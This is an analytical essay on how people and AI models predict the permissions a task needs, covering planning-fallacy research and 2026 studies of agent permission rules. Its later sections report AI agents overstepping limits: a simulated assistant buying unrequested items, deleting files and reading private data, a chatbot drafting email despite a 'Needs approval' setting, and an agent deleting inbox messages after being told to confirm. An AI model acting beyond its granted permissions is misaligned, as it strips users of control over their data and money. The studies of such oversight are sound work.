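The table compares the share that each group gave to "all other problems" with the share it should have given, based on the answers of similar people who saw the full tree. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows what part of the missing branches' share each group added to "all other problems".

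| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | Correct "other" on the pruned tree | Actual "other" on the pruned tree | Part of the missing share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

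People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The first group of students, for example, attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% among students who saw the full tree.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the missing branches. That seems too harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing branches' share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved only 16%. But the samples were small, and even the mechanics moved less than half of what they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

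People may make this error because they judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call availability. They may also count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches, such as by treating a faulty starter as a battery problem, or assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested all three explanations. It identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates and found that ambiguous categories added to the error.

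In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. An incomplete list can therefore make the whole task look easier. An access request form that leaves out a whole kind of permission might have the same effect on the manager who fills it in.

The experiment measured whether people notice gaps in someone else's list, since the participants didn't have to write their own. Noticing gaps matters for permissions too, because a manager who suspects a list is too short can keep looking.

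### Plans and the problems they leave out

A manager who has no list to start from will probably imagine how the work will go and note what each step requires. Research on how people predict when they will finish a task gives some idea of what these plans contain. People often believe their own project will go as planned even though they know most similar projects have run late. This is called the planning fallacy.

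Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Those who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Four others had still not finished two semesters later. The students also gave a date that assumed everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished even by then.

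These pessimistic dates were less biased overall than the students' best guesses, but individually they were no more accurate. They missed the actual date by an average of 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 days for the best guesses, because some students now overestimated by a lot. Similarly, adding a large safety margin to a list of permissions could cover more of the needs without showing which of the extra permissions the work required.

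In another of their studies, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, an average of 71% of each student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experiences, and only 3% were about problems that might arise. The students were 84% certain on average that they would finish by the date they gave, but only 44% did.

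If people plan permissions in the same way, they will remember the ones they need if the work goes well but forget the ones they need if something fails. An engineer who imagines installing a new version of a program may list permission to install it but not permission to restore the old one.

But late work is only indirect evidence of forgotten steps. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the time people spend on a task from the date they finish it. Predictions of the finishing date tend to be more optimistic, because that date also depends on interruptions, other work and procrastination. A student who puts off a thesis for three weeks finishes late without having forgotten a step, and would not need any extra permissions. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, suggests that an incomplete idea of the steps is one reason for the planning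 fallacy, but delays alone cannot show how much of the fallacy is due to forgotten steps.

### Does breaking a task into parts help?

If people forget parts of a task, asking them to name the parts should help. Much of the research on this remedy builds on *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. They argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more probable.

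In the theory, s(A) is the support for description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a manager considers whether arranging a meeting will require access to anything besides the calendar, contacts and email. The manager gives "nothing else" a support of 8 and "something else" a support of 2, so the judged chance of needing something else is 2/10, or 20%. A colleague then asks separately about booking a room, ordering lunch and setting up a video call. If the manager gives these supports of 2, 1 and 1, the total is 4, and the judged chance rises to 4/12, or 33%, even though the meeting hasn't changed.

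This helps explain the fault-tree results. Brenner and Koehler (1999) write in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* that when people judge one possibility, they treat all the others as a single remainder. According to support theory, grouping them this way makes the evidence for them seem weaker. "All other problems" and "any other access the job may need" are both remainders of this kind.

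Kruger and Evans applied the idea to planning in 2004. In one experiment, described in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas), people predicted how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for gave longer estimates. Kruger and Evans concluded that people don't naturally think about such tasks in enough detail, and that listing the parts brings neglected ones to mind.

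But Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that naming parts of a task can also shorten people's estimates of how long it will take. They asked 152 students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry. Students whose instructions mentioned bold and italic text, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students whose instructions mentioned no parts. Those whose instructions mentioned special phonetic characters gave the longest estimates. Hadjichristidis and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "disease". The examples apparently drew people's attention away from more common diseases.

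Another of their experiments matters more for permissions, because a permission list depends on the steps people think of, and this experiment recorded those steps as well as time estimates. In it, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date after a run. They gave longer estimates when the question mentioned the first step, taking off their running clothes, than when it mentioned the last, putting on the clothes they had chosen. But when asked later which activities they had thought of, the two groups listed about the same number. A longer time estimate therefore doesn't prove that someone has thought of more steps.

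The wider evidence on this remedy is also mixed. Roy (2019) cites studies in which breaking down a task helped people who tended to underestimate its duration, and others in which it made no difference. Wiese and colleagues write in their review that the method seems to work less well when a task has few parts, has easy parts or is far in the future. Detailed plans have sometimes made predictions even more optimistic. Asking people directly about possible obstacles has worked in some studies and failed in others, perhaps because people who want to finish soon dismiss the problems they think of.

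A poster by Carney (2023) reports that breaking down a task raises time estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than missing knowledge. If the same is true of permissions, breaking down the task would be least useful when the task is new, because the grantor's main difficulty then is not knowing how the work will go.

Wiese and colleagues tested a different remedy, planning backward from the finished task. In the first of their four experiments, 232 students planned an afternoon of getting ready for a date on a timeline. Some worked from the evening back to the afternoon, some worked forward, and the rest could choose. In all four experiments, students who planned backward predicted later finishing times than the others. The fourth also recorded when people actually finished, and those who had planned backward had made less optimistic predictions. Participants'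 answers suggested that the unfamiliar order made them think of obstacles and steps they would otherwise have missed.

Planning backward might be particularly useful for permissions that people need only at the end of a job. Some of the cloud roles that D'Antoni and colleagues studied created resources early and deleted them much later. An engineer who plans backward starts with the finished job, when the temporary resources are gone, and so has to think about who will delete them.

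Past cases may be a better guide than any way of imagining the future. In a fourth study, Buehler and colleagues told some students to connect their predictions with their past experiences, and the optimistic bias disappeared. Wiese and colleagues also cite evidence that comparing a large construction project with similar earlier ones reduces delays and overspending, but they note that people can rarely identify a set of comparable projects. An administrator who has set up accounts for 30 new accountants can look up what they later asked for, but may have no such record for the first employee who negotiates with a new kind of supplier.

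### Lists that nobody can finish

People would still leave some things out even if they remembered everything they knew. In the 1970s, the computer scientist John McCarthy tried to write common-sense knowledge in logic so that programs could reason with it. He found that he could not fully state the conditions for even a simple action to succeed, and called this the qualification problem.

McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat must not leak, and it needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. People can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to use, and someone will still think of another. McCarthy proposed letting a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts suggest otherwise, and withdraw the conclusion if new facts reveal an obstacle.

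An assistant that has to fix a failing build needs to read the code, change it and run the tests. This is enough if the fault is in the same repository as the code, the tests don't depend on an outside service and no password has expired. Otherwise, the assistant may also need access to another repository, the service's settings or the store of passwords. The user could add all three to the list, but each would be enough only under further conditions.

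Still, the qualification problem is less serious for permissions than for actions in general. Many of the conditions an action depends on, such as a working power supply, have nothing to do with access. One permission can also cover many circumstances, since the right to edit a file is enough to fix any fault in it, including faults nobody has imagined. A grant can therefore be sufficient even when nobody can list everything that might go wrong. But the grantor usually cannot prove in advance that a grant is sufficient unless it covers nearly everything.

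Economists study a related problem in contracts. A company that hires a supplier for ten years cannot write down what each side must do in every situation that might arise. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that when listing every right is too costly, it matters who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They called these rights the residual rights of control. In their theory, a machine's owner holds these rights over it.

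Every grant of permissions also assigns residual rights, or the power to decide about unforeseen needs. If a system refuses everything that its rules don't mention, the administrator keeps that power. A wildcard grant covers forgotten needs, but it also lets the person or program that receives it decide whether an unforeseen action is acceptable.

The parties to a contract may foresee an event and still leave it out because describing it would take too much work, or because no court could check whether it had happened. Choosing among thousands of cloud permissions takes a similar kind of effort to describing events in a contract.

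Some economists doubt that unforeseen events matter as much as this suggests. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that, under certain assumptions, parties who cannot describe future events can still write a contract that works as well as one that describes them all. They only need to foresee what they could gain or lose, and can fill in the details once an event has happened. For permissions, this would mean that a company might be able to set a sensible spending limit for an assistant without knowing what it will buy. But the result depends on the parties knowing the range of possible gains and losses. Someone who has never imagined that an assistant could publish private code has probably not estimated the loss from it.

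### Needs that nobody has considered

An administrator may know that a task could require access to the payroll but have little idea how likely this is. The cost threshold can deal with this case, but not with one where the administrator never thought of the payroll.

Suppose the threshold is 2%, and the administrator thinks the chance of needing the payroll is either 1% or 5%, and considers both equally likely. The average is 3%, so granting access is the better choice. Only the average matters because the expected losses from granting and withholding access both change in proportion to the probability. The administrator can therefore use the rule while uncertain of the probability, although more information might change the decision.

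The estimates may be badly wrong, however, especially when people feel sure. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Administrators may judge familiar jobs better than these people judged causes of death, but even a small fraction of this overconfidence would make a 2% threshold hard to apply, because a permission that seems to have a 1% chance of being needed could really have a 5% chance.

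Experts can also overlook a possibility entirely, even when the stakes are high. Slovic and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, safety depended on the five emergency cooling systems failing independently, but their electrical cables ran so close together that a single fire damaged all five.

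An organisation can estimate how often unconsidered needs arise, although nobody can estimate the chance of a particular one. If 15 of its last 50 new projects required a permission that nobody had listed, it can expect the same in about 30% of future projects. It can use this figure to decide how much time to allow for delays and whether to have an administrator on call. It can also use these past cases to judge a broad scope as a whole. If the scope would have covered the missing permission in nine of the 15 cases, it would have been useful in 18% of projects, and the organisation can compare this share with its threshold for granting the scope. These figures don't help it choose a particular narrow permission.

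The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. Suppose an assistant's log contains 2,000 actions, and 30 permissions appear in it only once. The chance that its next action will need a permission not yet in the log is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%. If the actions are independent, a task with 40 actions has about a 45% chance of needing at least one such permission.

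The calculation assumes that future work will resemble past work. A new kind of task will probably need unfamiliar permissions more often, and its actions tend to come in groups, so the 45% is only a starting point. But a figure based on records is probably more reliable than a guess about "anything else", which the students with the pruned fault trees got wrong.

### From causes and durations to permissions

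Most of these experiments measured how people judge causes or times, not how they choose permissions. A service usually publishes a catalogue of its permissions, so the person granting them has to recognise the right ones instead of recalling them. This should prevent many of the omissions that come from forgetting. The catalogue resembles the full fault tree, with every branch visible. Android had 134 permissions when Felt and colleagues studied it, and a developer who spent ten seconds on each could read through the list in about 22 minutes.

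People can choose badly even from a short list of permissions. Some professionals did so with PostgreSQL's few privileges, and Android developers confused permissions with similar names. People can recognise the right permission only if they understand what it allows and which operations the work will involve.

Catalogues also list operations but usually not the particular resources a task will involve. A user who asks for a build to be fixed can find "write to a repository" in the catalogue, but not which repository contains the fault. If the task will create a new database, that resource doesn't exist yet. Users can't identify these resources by reading the catalogue more carefully, because they depend on how the work is done.

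The psychological evidence therefore applies best to the steps that people imagine before they look for permissions. It suggests that they will mostly imagine the work going well and will overestimate how complete their list is. We can't use it to estimate how many permissions they will miss, because forgetting a step matters only if that step requires access that the other steps don't.

None of these experiments asked people to list the permissions a new task would need and then compared the list with what the task required. A direct test could randomly assign people to three groups. One would write the list from memory, one would choose from a catalogue, and one would plan the task backward before choosing from the same catalogue. Each person would then do the task, requesting any missing permissions, and the researchers would remove unused permissions to see whether the task still worked.

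If giving people a catalogue of permissions eliminated most omissions, forgetting would be the main problem, and better forms and checklists could largely solve it. If people with a catalogue and a careful plan still missed many permissions, they probably wouldn't have known enough about the work itself. Investigators could check this by asking participants to choose from the same catalogue again after finishing the task. Those who then chose correctly would have understood the permissions all along and lacked only knowledge of what the task involved.

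## Rules that ordinary users write for AI agents

A user who can't list the permissions a new task will need can still write rules about kinds of action. For example, they might let an AI agent add calendar events at any time but never delete files. Rules like these can cover tasks nobody has planned, because they depend on what the user is willing to allow. But the user has to decide that before seeing a particular case.

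### Three ways to approve an agent's actions

Some agents ask the user to approve each action before they carry it out. The user can then see the actual recipient, file or amount of money, but may have to answer a great many requests. People tend to stop reading them, and users of one coding agent approve 93%, according to a figure cited by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*

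Other agents pass each proposed action to a language model, which either lets it run or refers it to the user. This means fewer interruptions, but the user can't easily find out what the model will let through.

Users who write standing rules decide in advance whether each kind of action should always run, never run or wait for approval. If they choose approval, they still have to decide later whether to allow the action.

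Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems, most of them academic, to see what users can specify. In five, users cannot state any permissions, and software predicts them from the user's request or other context. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never". Three use labels that mark data as private or public, two have structured rules, and one lets users write rules as program code. (One system accepts both ordinary language and fixed choices.)

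With *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), a user can write that an agent may see the calendar for July, and the software turns this into a formal permission for the user to check. The user still has to keep track of overlapping permissions, since removing one may leave another that allows the same access.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found much cruder controls. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval for every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each action, but it sometimes created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

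Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. This could be a problem if people forget their rules, as many Google users forgot which apps they had authorised.

### An experiment with standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three arrangements in an experiment with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 scripted actions while it sorted email, arranged a ride to the airport and finished planning a trip.

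Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond them. The assistant tried to call the airport to confirm a flight, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, delete an old work timesheet, post publicly about the trip, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant should act on its own, ask first or never do it. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up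 the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

| Result | Approving every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

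The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with model review. The rules reduced the number of requests but did not reliably save time, and participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

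Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until later. The other 26 rules settled the decision in advance: 10 were "allow" and 16 were "never". Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

The 26 "never" rules blocked 31 of the 46 cases of overreach they covered (67%), whereas participants refused only 66 of the 199 cases that their "ask" rules sent back to them (33%). However, the "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions.

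Rule-writers approved much more overreach than the other groups, although everyone saw the same descriptions. This may be partly because participants with "never" rules received no requests about the actions those rules covered, which left the more permissive people to answer. But this cannot explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who received no request about an action would have refused it, the group would still have approved 133 of 245 cases, or 54%. Perhaps people who have written rules feel protected and become less careful, but the experiment did not test this.

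The study has other limits. Yan was its only author, and the day was simulated, so nobody risked their own money or data. Yan also recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group, to bring its size closer to the others. Among the people recruited before that, the difference from approving every action was slightly larger (25.0 points), but only 16 of them wrote rules. The difference from model review was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The three designs also differed in when people decided and how many requests they saw, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules.

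In practice, software would also have to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan assigned the 18 actions to categories by hand, but also built a program that uses a language model to categorise an agent's tools. In a test with simulated "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the rest. An instruction that no software enforces can fail completely. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway.

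### Why most people chose "ask"

The many "ask" rules could mean that people avoid firm rules even when they know what they want. Before the simulated day, participants judged two examples from each category. In 22 cases, the participant gave the same firm answer to both, "allow" or "never". Participants wrote the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in ten.

Some participants then approved actions they had earlier rejected. "Ask" rules sent overreaching actions back to participants, and 56 of these matched examples that the same person had answered with "never". Participants approved 24 of the 56. The wording may have contributed, because the earlier examples stated that the user hadn't asked for the action, while the later requests described only the action, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants may have assumed that the action was part of the task.

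But "ask" can also be a sensible answer from someone who doesn't yet know the case. In 66 cases, participants gave different answers to the two examples in a category, and 53 of these led to "ask" rules. No firm rule could have matched both answers. The simulated day posed the same problem, because three of the four categories contained both necessary actions and overreach. A "never" rule for sending information would have blocked a reply to a dinner invitation, and an "allow" rule would have let the assistant post publicly about the trip.

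Private information was the exception. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything necessary. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that both actions would be overreach, and a request to plan a budget could well require bank transactions.

The counts mostly support the second explanation. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 104 came from participants whose earlier answers had been mixed or had both been "ask". But postponing a decision is useful only if people decide better once they see the case. These participants often decided badly, judged by what the tasks required, since they approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

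Yan suggests that more specific rules, based on the recipient or the amount for example, might make it easier to decide in advance. Limits on amounts would not have helped much here. The one necessary purchase, a $35 ride to the airport, cost more than the unnecessary insurance or lounge pass, so any per-purchase limit that allowed the ride would also have allowed the other two. A $40 limit for the whole day would have worked if the assistant had booked the ride first. But in one of the two sequences Yan used, the insurance came before the ride, and buying it would have left too little for the ride.

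Software practitioners report setting more limits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners who used AI agents, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About half of the 107 (50.5%) said they set limits in advance, while 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Most said they would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrative control of their computer (56.1%), but only 23.4% ruled out deletion completely. These figures are self-reported, so they are not directly comparable with the rules in Yan's experiment.

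*Hedwig* (Shukla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for coding agents to learn when to involve the developer. Drawing on its survey of developers, it distinguishes firm boundaries that software should always enforce from preferences about when the agent should consult the user. An "ask" rule can express the second kind of preference, even though it doesn't set a boundary.

### Predicting what a user would allow

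If people prefer to decide case by case, software might learn from their decisions and answer some requests for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with 205 people in the US. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which of their data it could share with various tools. They could choose to share an item always, share it this time but be asked again, refuse it this time but be asked again, or never share it.

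Participants' choices depended heavily on context. On average, they chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Their choices also varied within travel, where they gave permanent access to 43.9% of data requested through a calendar but only 17.8% of data requested through cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A single rule for travel would have suited many participants poorly.

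Wu and colleagues then built a program to predict the answers. It gives a language model the user's past decisions and some information about them, such as their age and attitude to privacy. It also uses the answers of people who made similar choices, much as a shopping site recommends products. They tested the program on questions without giving it that user's answers to them.

The program predicted 85.1% of the answers correctly when it had the user's full decision history, 77.7% when it had a history of only one to four questions, and 66.9% when it had none. The last figure is lower than the 69.3% that a program would have scored by always guessing "share", since 5,244 of the 7,563 answers were "always share". Past decisions were therefore much more useful than the other information about the user.

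The program was 94.4% accurate when it answered only the requests it was most confident about, but these made up just 25.9% of all requests. Its predictions tended to be least accurate for sensitive data. It was always right about hobbies and interests, on which people largely agreed, but right only 59.1% of the time about payment details.

All these figures exclude requests for which the participant wanted to be asked again. Across the whole study, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7% of the time, so more than half of their answers postponed the final decision, as most of the rules in Yan's experiment did. Because the test leaves those answers out, it doesn't measure how often the program would make a decision that the user wanted to make personally.

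*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reused these data and kept the "ask me next time" answers. It combined the data with four other studies of privacy choices and asked language models to predict each person's answers from background information, such as attitudes and experience with AI, but no past decisions. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. This figure covers all five studies, most of which were not about agent permissions, and each question had more possible answers than just sharing or refusing. Even so, it suggests that general information about a person is a poor substitute for knowing their past decisions.

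Past approvals can also be misleading. Salerno and colleagues found that 33.6% of practitioners had become less careful about permission requests over time, and some interviewees approved requests because they were in a hurry. Software that learned from these approvals might treat fatigue as a lasting preference. Wu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using only answers in which people chose "always" or "never", but a product that learned from everyday clicks would still have it.

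### Needing access and being willing to give it

People can know that a task needs a piece of data and still not want to share it, and they may be happy to share data that the task doesn't need. Wu and colleagues asked participants both which data a task required and which data they would share. The table compares their answers with the data that the investigators said each tool required. It counts both permanent and one-time sharing.

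| Participant's judgement | Investigators' judgement | Participant shared the data |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Necessary | 89% |
| Unnecessary | Necessary | 67% |
| Necessary | Unnecessary | 78% |
| Unnecessary | Unnecessary | 38% |

People shared more when they thought the data were necessary, so better knowledge of what a task needs would probably improve their decisions. But it would not remove every mismatch, because participants withheld 11% of the data they correctly considered necessary and shared 38% of the data they correctly considered unnecessary. They answered questions about an imaginary assistant, and might have been more careful with their own records.

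Users' willingness to let an agent act can also depend on seeing the result first. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to use a real agent for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. The agent obviously needed permission to send email. Yet on a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 on average. Students regretted actions the agent took without showing them first, even when they rated the outcome as successful. They might have approved the same email after reading it. The sample was small and the email account was only a test account, but a list of needed permissions would have missed what bothered these students.

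The reverse happened in Yan's experiment. Nearly everyone who was asked let the assistant call the airport, although the assigned tasks didn't require it. Yan counts this as overreach, which is correct by the standard of the task, but many participants may have welcomed the help. The share of overreach blocked therefore measures how closely the actions matched the task, not the user's wishes.

Suppose a user won't let an agent give their passport number to a booking tool that needs it. A test of the user's foresight would count this refusal as under-granting, which lowers recall, even though the user may have known that the tool needed the number. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants withheld passport information in 54% of the requests for it. To tell a bad prediction from a deliberate refusal, a researcher has to ask people both what they think the task needs and what they are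 willing to allow.

Refusing a permission can also change which permissions a task needs. A user who doesn't want an agent to read their phone's location can type in the departure city instead, and the agent no longer needs location access to find a flight.

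## How well AI models predict the permissions a task needs

Administrators sometimes grant broad access to save the effort of choosing narrow permissions. A language model can write a list of permissions in seconds, so it could write a new one for every task. This would remove that reason for granting broad access, even if the model predicted a task's needs no better than a person does.

In 2026, researchers tested how good such lists are. Their results also help to show whether prediction is difficult because of the predictor's limitations, which better models should overcome, or because nobody can know some of a task's needs before the work starts.

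### Missing and surplus permissions in the same list

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. A model sees the instruction and the terminal environment, then lists which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct lists. Programs check whether the permissions on the model's list let the agent complete the task and whether they let an attack succeed.

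Leading models often left out permissions that the task required while also granting access that was sensitive or that the task didn't use. A model that makes both errors has to get better at identifying which files a task needs. If it were only too cautious or only too generous, its user could correct this by telling it to grant more or less access.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently. Some listed too many permissions, which exposed sensitive files, and others listed too few, which could easily make the task fail. Combining several answers from the same model would therefore probably not help much, since this works best when the errors differ between answers.

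Yan and colleagues think models struggle because they have to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer. Their method separates the two jobs. The model first simulates the task from beginning to end and lists any access the steps might require, without trying to keep the list short. It then checks whether the task justifies each entry and how sensitive the access is. When fixing a failing build, the model might initially include the test settings, the list of libraries and a file of passwords, then remove the password file if no step used it.

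On sensitive tasks, this improved success by up to 15.8% for models whose lists had been too narrow. It also made attacks less successful against every model tested. The models and the tasks stayed the same, so some of the original errors must have come from how the models approached the job. But a simulation can include only the steps the model thinks of, and people who break a task into parts have the same limitation.

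### Agents that grant permissions to other agents

Some agents delegate parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, and decide what each may access. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in this managing role on 41 simulated projects in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The manager could open only some of the files itself, so it had to delegate.

With every model, the subagents used less than half of the files they received. The share ranged from 11.7% for GLM-4.7-Flash to 49.2% for Claude Fable 5. The managers were more precise with tools, and the subagents used between 22.4% and 79.9% of those they received.

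Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at granting file access, apart from GLM-4.7-Flash, which was bad at both. Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 58.9%, but their file precision differed by only three percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its file precision was only 36.6%.

These figures come from records of use, so they count files that were opened needlessly as needed and leave out needed files that were never opened. Some of the extra permissions may also have been reasonable. If a manager can't look inside a folder, it may not know which file contains the answer, so it could make sense to grant access to the whole folder.

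### Choosing from 15 permissions

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested prediction on simpler tasks. A language model invented 600 requests that employees of a fictional software company might give an agent. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the permissions it required, chosen from a list of 15 that included reading the company's database and sending email to outsiders. Most requests required two to four permissions.

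In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of these tasks and tested it on the other 100. It granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of the test tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only six examples, granted unnecessary permissions on 42% and withheld necessary ones on 11%. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and dates from October 2025, so stronger models may do better, although Noyan calls it a frontier model.

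Both predictors give each permission a confidence score, and the system grants the permissions that score above a threshold. The strict setting in the table requires 80% confidence for every permission. The middle setting requires 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on how risky the permission is, and the loose setting requires 50%, 30% or 10%. Precision is the average across the 15 permissions.

| Predictor | Setting | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision |
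|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | Strict | 27% | 94% |
| Small trained model | Middle | 21% | 90% |
| Small trained model | Loose | 16% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Strict | 22% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Middle | 11% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Loose | 10% | 70% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should have a precision of at least 90% and leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission. None of the settings Noyan tried met both conditions.

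The loose setting helped Haiku very little. It reduced the share of tasks with a missing permission by one percentage point, but lowered precision by about 14 points. A tenth of the tasks still lacked a permission that Haiku had scored below 50%, so lowering the threshold a little more would not necessarily have included those permissions.

Noyan attributes most of the remaining errors to permissions that are too coarse. For example, the right to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive data, and it accounted for 25% of the small model's unnecessary grants in a setting between strict and middle. This explanation is only partly convincing. A coarse permission makes an unnecessary grant more dangerous, but it doesn't change whether a task needs the database at all. Splitting the permission would also require more predictions.

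A shortage of training examples may explain some of the errors. Noyan reports that permissions that were rare in the data caused the most failures. In a hypothetical version of the system, using a fixed list to decide when the agent could email outsiders reduced the share of tasks with a missing permission from 21% to 18% and raised precision from 91.5% to 94%. The other missing permissions were spread almost evenly over the list of permissions, so no single rule could fix them.

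### Rules against dangerous combinations

Noyan also tested three rules that don't depend on the task. Each removes one permission from a dangerous pair. For instance, an agent that can read an uploaded file and send requests over the internet could leak the file, so one rule removes the permission to send requests.

The rules changed nothing when the small model had already narrowed the permissions, because its lists never contained a forbidden pair. Noyan then left out the model and applied the rules to everything each department was allowed to use. The rules blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security, 31% in data analysis and none in the other three departments.

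Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would not have used both permissions in the pair, so they were not dangerous in the way the rules assumed. All 28 of the blocked data analysis tasks required internet requests, but none required an uploaded file. The department's permission to read uploads was enough to trigger the rule.

Banning combinations of permissions before work starts still requires predicting which permissions the task needs. If the original grant is too broad, the ban can remove the one permission in a banned pair that the task needs. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it after using the first, but didn't test this.

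### Agreement on labels and the comparison with people

A predictor's score is only as good as the labels behind it. To check the labels in the first study, one expert independently chose the permissions for 60 of the 600 tasks. The expert and the model agreed on 97.1% of 688 decisions. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most tasks need few permissions. Noyan therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

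κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.917, which implies that chance would produce about 65% agreement, since (0.971 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.917. The expert then read the model's reasons for the 20 decisions on which they differed, and judged that their own label was wrong in ten, the model's was wrong in eight, and two were ambiguous. With the corrected labels, kappa rose to 0.967. The second study reports this higher figure as the result of independent checking, but only the 0.917 measures agreement before the expert saw the model's reasons.

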